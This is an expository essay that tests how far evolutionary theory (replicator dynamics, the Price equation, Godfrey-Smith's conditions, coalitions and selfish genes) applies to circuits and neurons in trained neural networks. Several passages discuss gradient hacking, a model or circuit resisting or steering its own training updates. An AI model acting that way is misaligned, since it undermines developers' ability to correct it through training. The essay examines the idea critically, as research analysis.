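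The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* proposes that circuits arise through competition. Early in training, a network contains several rival circuits, and those that generalise badly lose out as more data arrive. The post starts from the discrete replicator equation and notes that its types can be anything from organisms to hairstyles.

A related theory of coalitions, which its author hopes to apply to circuits in Claude, adds an argument about noise. In a finite population, chance outweighs selection when a fitness difference is much smaller than one divided by the population size. In a population of 1,000, selection would barely act on a fitness reduction of 0.0001, but it would act on an increase of 0.01. A trait with that small immediate reduction and larger delayed increase could survive until the increase arrives, so evolution can appear to plan ahead.

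According to the theory, when cheats do better than cooperators within each group but groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats, selection may favour groups that keep out strangers, punish cheats and limit internal competition. Once the members can reproduce only together, the group has become a new individual. Coalitions may also form around a shared core. For example, many chemical pathways in a cell have too little effect for selection to improve them separately, but they have more effect when they feed into one central pathway. If circuits behave similarly, a language model's inconsistent behaviour might come from conflicts among its parts that training is too noisy to remove.

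A more worrying comparison is between meiotic drive and *gradient hacking*, the idea that a model could influence its own training. A circuit might resist the updates that would otherwise remove it, much as a driving gene spreads without helping its carrier. Sexual reproduction limits such genes by reshuffling the genome every generation, which breaks up combinations of genes that help each other spread, but gradient descent has no equivalent process.

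### Conditions for a unit of selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates four questions that people often confuse in debates about units of selection. Genes, for example, produce copies of themselves, but the number of copies depends largely on the survival of whole organisms. Similarly, training updates the parts of a network based on a loss computed for the whole network, so anyone who calls circuits units of selection has to specify which of these roles the circuits fill.

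The best-known test for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1980 version, a population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that these conditions do not guarantee change. One of his examples, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, has twelve people, four at each of three levels of wealth. Richer people have more children, and their children tend to be richer than other people's. But children also tend to be poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel out, so the next generation again has four people at each level.

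Lewontin's conditions can also hold by accident. Tall individuals may have more offspring through luck, or because they happen to carry some other useful trait. To exclude such cases, Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different *rates* of reproduction. He refers to rates because counting offspring can miss differences in speed. If cells of one type split in two every day and cells of another type every two days, each cell leaves two offspring, but the first type takes over. Inheritance can be inexact, as long as offspring are more like their parents than like other members of the population.

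The philosopher Samir Okasha used the Price equation to argue for a different refinement, in which the fundamental condition is a correlation between an individual's fitness and the average trait of its offspring. Godfrey-Smith objects that this condition can hold when all the parents are identical. If the parents are all the same height but those with the most children happen to have the tallest children, average height rises, but not because of differences in height among the parents.

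### A neuron that turns as it grows

The small ReLU networks described earlier, whose neurons turn towards a useful direction as they grow, provide a test case. In the earlier pair of neurons, neuron A already points in the useful direction and neuron B starts at right angles to it. The trait is a neuron's *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between its incoming weights and the useful direction.

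| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Average, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Share after turning | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Alignment at the start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alignment after turning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because neurons A and B differ in alignment, A grows faster while B is still turning. But both end up with the same alignment, so the starting alignments can't be inferred from the final ones.

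How much of the improvement is due to selection depends on how the Price equation is applied. In the usual split, 0.30 of the 0.50 rise comes from selection, meaning the neurons' changing shares, and 0.20 comes from their turning. In Okasha's version, none comes from selection and all 0.50 comes from turning, because both neurons end with the same alignment, so fitness cannot correlate with it. Applying the usual split to each tiny step of training and adding up the results gives about 0.18 for selection and 0.32 for turning.

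The step-by-step figure differs because a neuron hardly turns in one step, so it inherits its alignment almost perfectly from the step before. Over the whole phase, however, none of the original difference remains. Biologists face a milder form of this problem. Godfrey-Smith notes that species with overlapping generations have no natural shortest interval over which to measure evolution. Organisms still have births and typical generation lengths, which neurons lack.

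The squared-weight paths described earlier come closer to passing the test, because their inputs and outputs stay fixed and only their size changes. A theorist could count each small unit of size as an individual and treat growth as reproduction. New units do exactly what the old ones do, so inheritance is perfect, and the more useful paths add units faster. All three of Godfrey-Smith's conditions then hold. However, these individuals exist only as a way of counting size. A unit cannot differ from the others on its path, so growth can change how much each path contributes but cannot produce a path that does something new.

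Some writers define heredity more loosely. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to ideas, languages and legal systems, which people retain through teaching and imitation. Its argument is about competition among whole AI systems, not parts of one network. Its more precise version of the conditions, which follows Godfrey-Smith, also requires retention "without developmental bias". The turning neurons don't meet that requirement because gradient descent pushes them all towards the same alignment.

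*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) proposes a wider category that has evolution by natural selection as one example and could also include things that never reproduce. It replaces differences in reproduction with differences in persistence, which is how long a state stays close to its initial value. Network parts can persist, but without weight decay, gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged whenever the loss has no slope along it, whether the weight is essential or useless. The most persistent parts may therefore be those that no training example affects.

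### Sorting and new variants

Selecting from a fixed set can't produce anything better than the set's best member, so complex adaptations usually take many rounds of selection, each starting from new variants of the previous winners. For example, if the target is a hidden string of 20 binary digits, the best of 1,000 random strings will probably match it in 16 or 17 places. A single string that starts with ten matches will reach all 20 after about 59 tries on average, if each try flips a random digit and keeps the change only when it helps.

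Erden stresses that training, viewed as selection, is a sorting process of this kind. The random starting weights supply all the variation, and training cannot generate more to build on what it has kept. Erden therefore proposes AI systems that add new variation locally where they need it. This might reduce forgetting, but only if later updates also preserve the old parts.

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about *neural Darwinism*, the theory that experience selects among groups of neurons that formed during development. *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) objects that the theory does not explain how the brain repeatedly generates new variants or how heredity would work, since a circuit that had found a good solution would have to pass it on to circuits that were doing worse. The paper assumes that the brain can do this and studies what would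 follow. Ordinary gradient descent has no such step, since it never copies the weights of one attention head into another.

Still, training does more than select among a network's starting weights. Neuron B acquired an alignment it initially lacked, and in the modular addition experiments some circles returned after researchers had removed them. Gradient descent produces new behaviour by changing parts in place, and each change is already directed towards a lower loss. Godfrey-Smith accepts that evolution can work with directed variation, but notes that selection may then explain less of the result. In the string example, a rule that calculated which digits were wrong and flipped them would need no selection.

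Network parts generally lack heredity in the biological sense, and their new variants do not arise by copying. But the conclusions borrowed from evolutionary theory depend on different premises, and some of these conclusions do not require heredity.

### An early advantage compounds

This conclusion combines two claims. The first is that a lasting difference in fitness produces an ever larger difference in shares. If two types start out equal and one multiplies by 1.1 each generation while the other stays constant, the ratio between them reaches 117 to 1 after 50 generations. This assumes that each type grows in proportion to its size. The exact identity for squared weights meets that assumption for as long as one path remains more useful than the other, but fully connected layers and optimisers like Adam generally do not meet it.

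The replicator equation does not imply the second claim, that a head start is enough for a type to take over, because the ratio between the shares of equally fit types stays constant. A head start does widen in products of three or more weights, but only because these products grow faster than in proportion to their size.

A related biological result does carry over to squared weights. *Selection As Noisy Channel* uses J. B. S. Haldane's calculation of what it costs a population to replace one gene variant with another. Let the better variant have a small advantage $s$ and a share $p$ that starts at $p_0$. Each generation, mean fitness falls short of its maximum by about $s(1-p)$, which is also the rate at which $\ln p$ grows. The total shortfall by the time the variant has taken over is therefore

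$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

The total is 4.6 for a variant that starts at 1%, whatever the size of its advantage. Similarly, the growth rate of a squared-weight path must add up to 4.6 over training for the path to grow from 0.01 to 1. A steeper slope shortens the time but leaves the total unchanged. The formula fails for weights that grow at a speed independent of their size.

### Rivals exclude each other

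Biologists expect one competitor to exclude another if both depend on the same limited resource and one uses it better. For network parts that reduce the same errors, the resource is the remaining error. With squared weights, one path excludes another only if something such as weight decay keeps their fitnesses unequal.

The outcome also depends on how much the rival paths overlap in the examples they help on. Suppose three training examples each have a target of 1, and a squared-weight path A adds its size to the output on the first two. With weak weight decay, a small path B that helps only on the second example dies out, because A has left almost no error there. If B helps on the second and third examples instead, it has its own niche, in ecological terms, because it can grow by reducing the error that A leaves on the third. Both paths then survive and each settle at a size of about two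 thirds.

This conclusion therefore requires that the parts' functions overlap and that training keeps penalizing the weaker part. Neither premise follows from the replicator equation. A researcher can check the first by measuring which errors each part reduces, and the second by measuring how the training rule treats parts that have stopped helping.

### Small differences vanish in noise

In a finite population, each generation is a random sample of the one before. If two variants start with equal shares and one has an advantage of 0.001, the favored one almost always takes over in a population of 10,000, but only about 52% of the time in a population of 100. More generations would not raise that figure, because chance usually eliminates one of the variants within a few hundred generations.

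Network parts have no population size for this calculation. The closest counterpart to sampling noise is the error in slopes estimated from minibatches, but it behaves differently. Suppose a weight's true slope is steady at 0.01 and each minibatch estimate has a random error of about 0.1. After 100 steps, the accumulated trend is as large as the typical accumulated error, and after 10,000 steps it is ten times as large. Small steady differences can therefore show up in longer training, if the step size does not shrink too soon and nothing else removes the part first.

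An organism's life also yields only a few outcomes, such as whether it survived and how many offspring it had, while each training step yields an estimate of the loss's slope for every weight. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that calculating gradients directly is a vastly more efficient way to reach the same update than natural selection. Limits that biologists derived for natural selection may therefore not hold for network training.

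The coalition theory depends on such a limit. Suppose that selfish behaviour gives a group member an advantage of $s$ and reduces the group's fitness by $r$ times as much. The theory predicts that the behaviour can spread and persist if

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{members}}} \le s \le \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{groups}}},$$

where each $N$ is an effective population size. With a million members, 1,000 groups and $r = 1$, this covers advantages from 0.000001 to 0.001. Ordinary training involves one network, so $N_{\text{groups}}$ would be 1, and the formula would allow a part to do enormous damage without being removed. Yet gradient descent routinely removes small sources of error from single networks. The formula assumes that selection works by comparing groups, whereas gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the loss of one network.

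### Selfish parts spread at the whole's expense

This conclusion requires that a part can grow independently of the network's performance, as driving genes can spread through biased inheritance. None of the equivalences provides a mechanism for this, because the parts are all trained on the same loss and the mutation models leave out conflict within a genome.

A circuit can still resist change if engineers have frozen its weights or blocked the gradient to them. It can also resist change if other parts depend on it, so that any small change to it would raise the loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 with circuit A, 0 with a better circuit B, and 0.5 with half of each. Training that starts at A may stay there. The network then performs worse than it could, but A did not spread by causing harm. Biological populations also get stuck at local fitness maxima without any selfish genes.

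The shared-loss argument does not rule out gradient hacking by a whole model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so its behaviour affects its later updates. If it almost never gives a certain answer, it gets almost no feedback on that answer, however high the reward would have been. Small steps along the true gradient still raise expected reward, but the model's current behaviour can influence which solution it reaches. The competing types here are ways of answering, and this kind of gradient hacking does not require any conflict between circuits.

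Gradient descent also lacks genetic reshuffling, but it does not need the protection that reshuffling gives organisms. Reshuffling protects organisms against genes that increase their own transmission while harming their carriers, and a network part has no separate transmission of this kind.

### Coalitions form and police their members

Policing requires members whose interests conflict. When every part of a network follows the same loss, no part gains by harming the others, so a coalition of parts has no cheats to punish. For a coalition to become a new individual, groups must also succeed or fail as units and pass on their organisation to later groups, but a single training run has no population of groups that reproduce.

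One circuit can nevertheless suppress another. In the gated networks described earlier, some paths corrected the errors of others, and the coalition theory's author has speculated that policing in language models might take the form of circuits that detect anomalies. But gradient descent would strengthen such a circuit simply because its corrections lower the loss. To show that it was policing, a researcher would have to find that the suppressed circuit could grow in some way other than by lowering the loss. They would also need evidence that the supposed coalition acts as a unit, since the Price equation's between-group term can be large even for groups that have no effect on their members.

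The idea of a shared core has better support, although it comes from gradient descent. In the neural race, paths shared by many tasks learned faster than dedicated ones because more training examples updated them. Weak connections could therefore receive a stronger training signal by feeding into a shared path, as the coalition theory suggests. This explanation does not involve reproduction, conflict or a limit on what selection can act on.

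The coalition theory's effects are claimed only to be possible in principle, and *Selection As Noisy Channel* describes the correspondence between selection and stochastic gradient descent as work in progress.

### Useful but inexact analogies

Defenders can accept most of these objections and reply that an analogy need not be exact to be useful. Buckman reports that the evolutionary view has helped him think through problems in machine learning and predict the field's future, though he does not claim it is perfect and expects a better one to replace it. The comparison can also help biologists. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, looks to machine learning for insight into how the trial and error of natural selection designs circuits in cells and nervous systems.

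The online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tests this defence in more detail. One participant lists facts about deep learning that evolution would lead us to expect:

| In deep learning | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Models overfit their training data | Species adapt to one niche and do badly elsewhere |
| Training on a new task erases circuits for the old one | Species in a new environment lose structures they no longer need |
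| Intermediate learning rates work best | Intermediate mutation rates work best |
| Models that resist attacks often perform worse overall | Resistant bacteria lose to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic |

A sceptic replies that the analogy is better than nothing, but that anyone who knows even a little about deep learning does not need it. For example, the best learning rate usually falls during training, which one would not obviously predict from the comparison with mutation rates. The first participant answers that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so someone clever might have predicted the fall. But that explanation came after the fact, and the sceptic regards such fits as weak evidence of predictive power.

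The sceptic also thinks the brain is a better analogy than evolution, since it inspired convolutional networks and the practice of replaying past experience during training. The sceptic knows of no comparable advance inspired by evolution. The defender responds that the evolutionary analogy may be more useful for predicting general facts than for suggesting designs, and that researchers mostly publish designs.

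Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different conclusion borrowed from evolution, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. The animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution, so it is poor evidence about AI training. The same reasoning applies to conclusions drawn from selfish genes, whose spread depends on a form of inheritance that network parts lack.

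The sceptics' case is strongest where researchers know how a part grows and can calculate the outcome, as with products of three weights. Researchers have no such growth law for transformers, so an evolutionary analogy can still help them decide what to look for. *Selection As Noisy Channel* cites a 2024 study by Ahuja and colleagues as evidence that circuits compete in transformers trained on artificial grammars. The evidence fits the prediction that circuits which generalise badly will lose out, but explaining it does not require heredity or separate interests, because new data raise the loss that those circuits cause.
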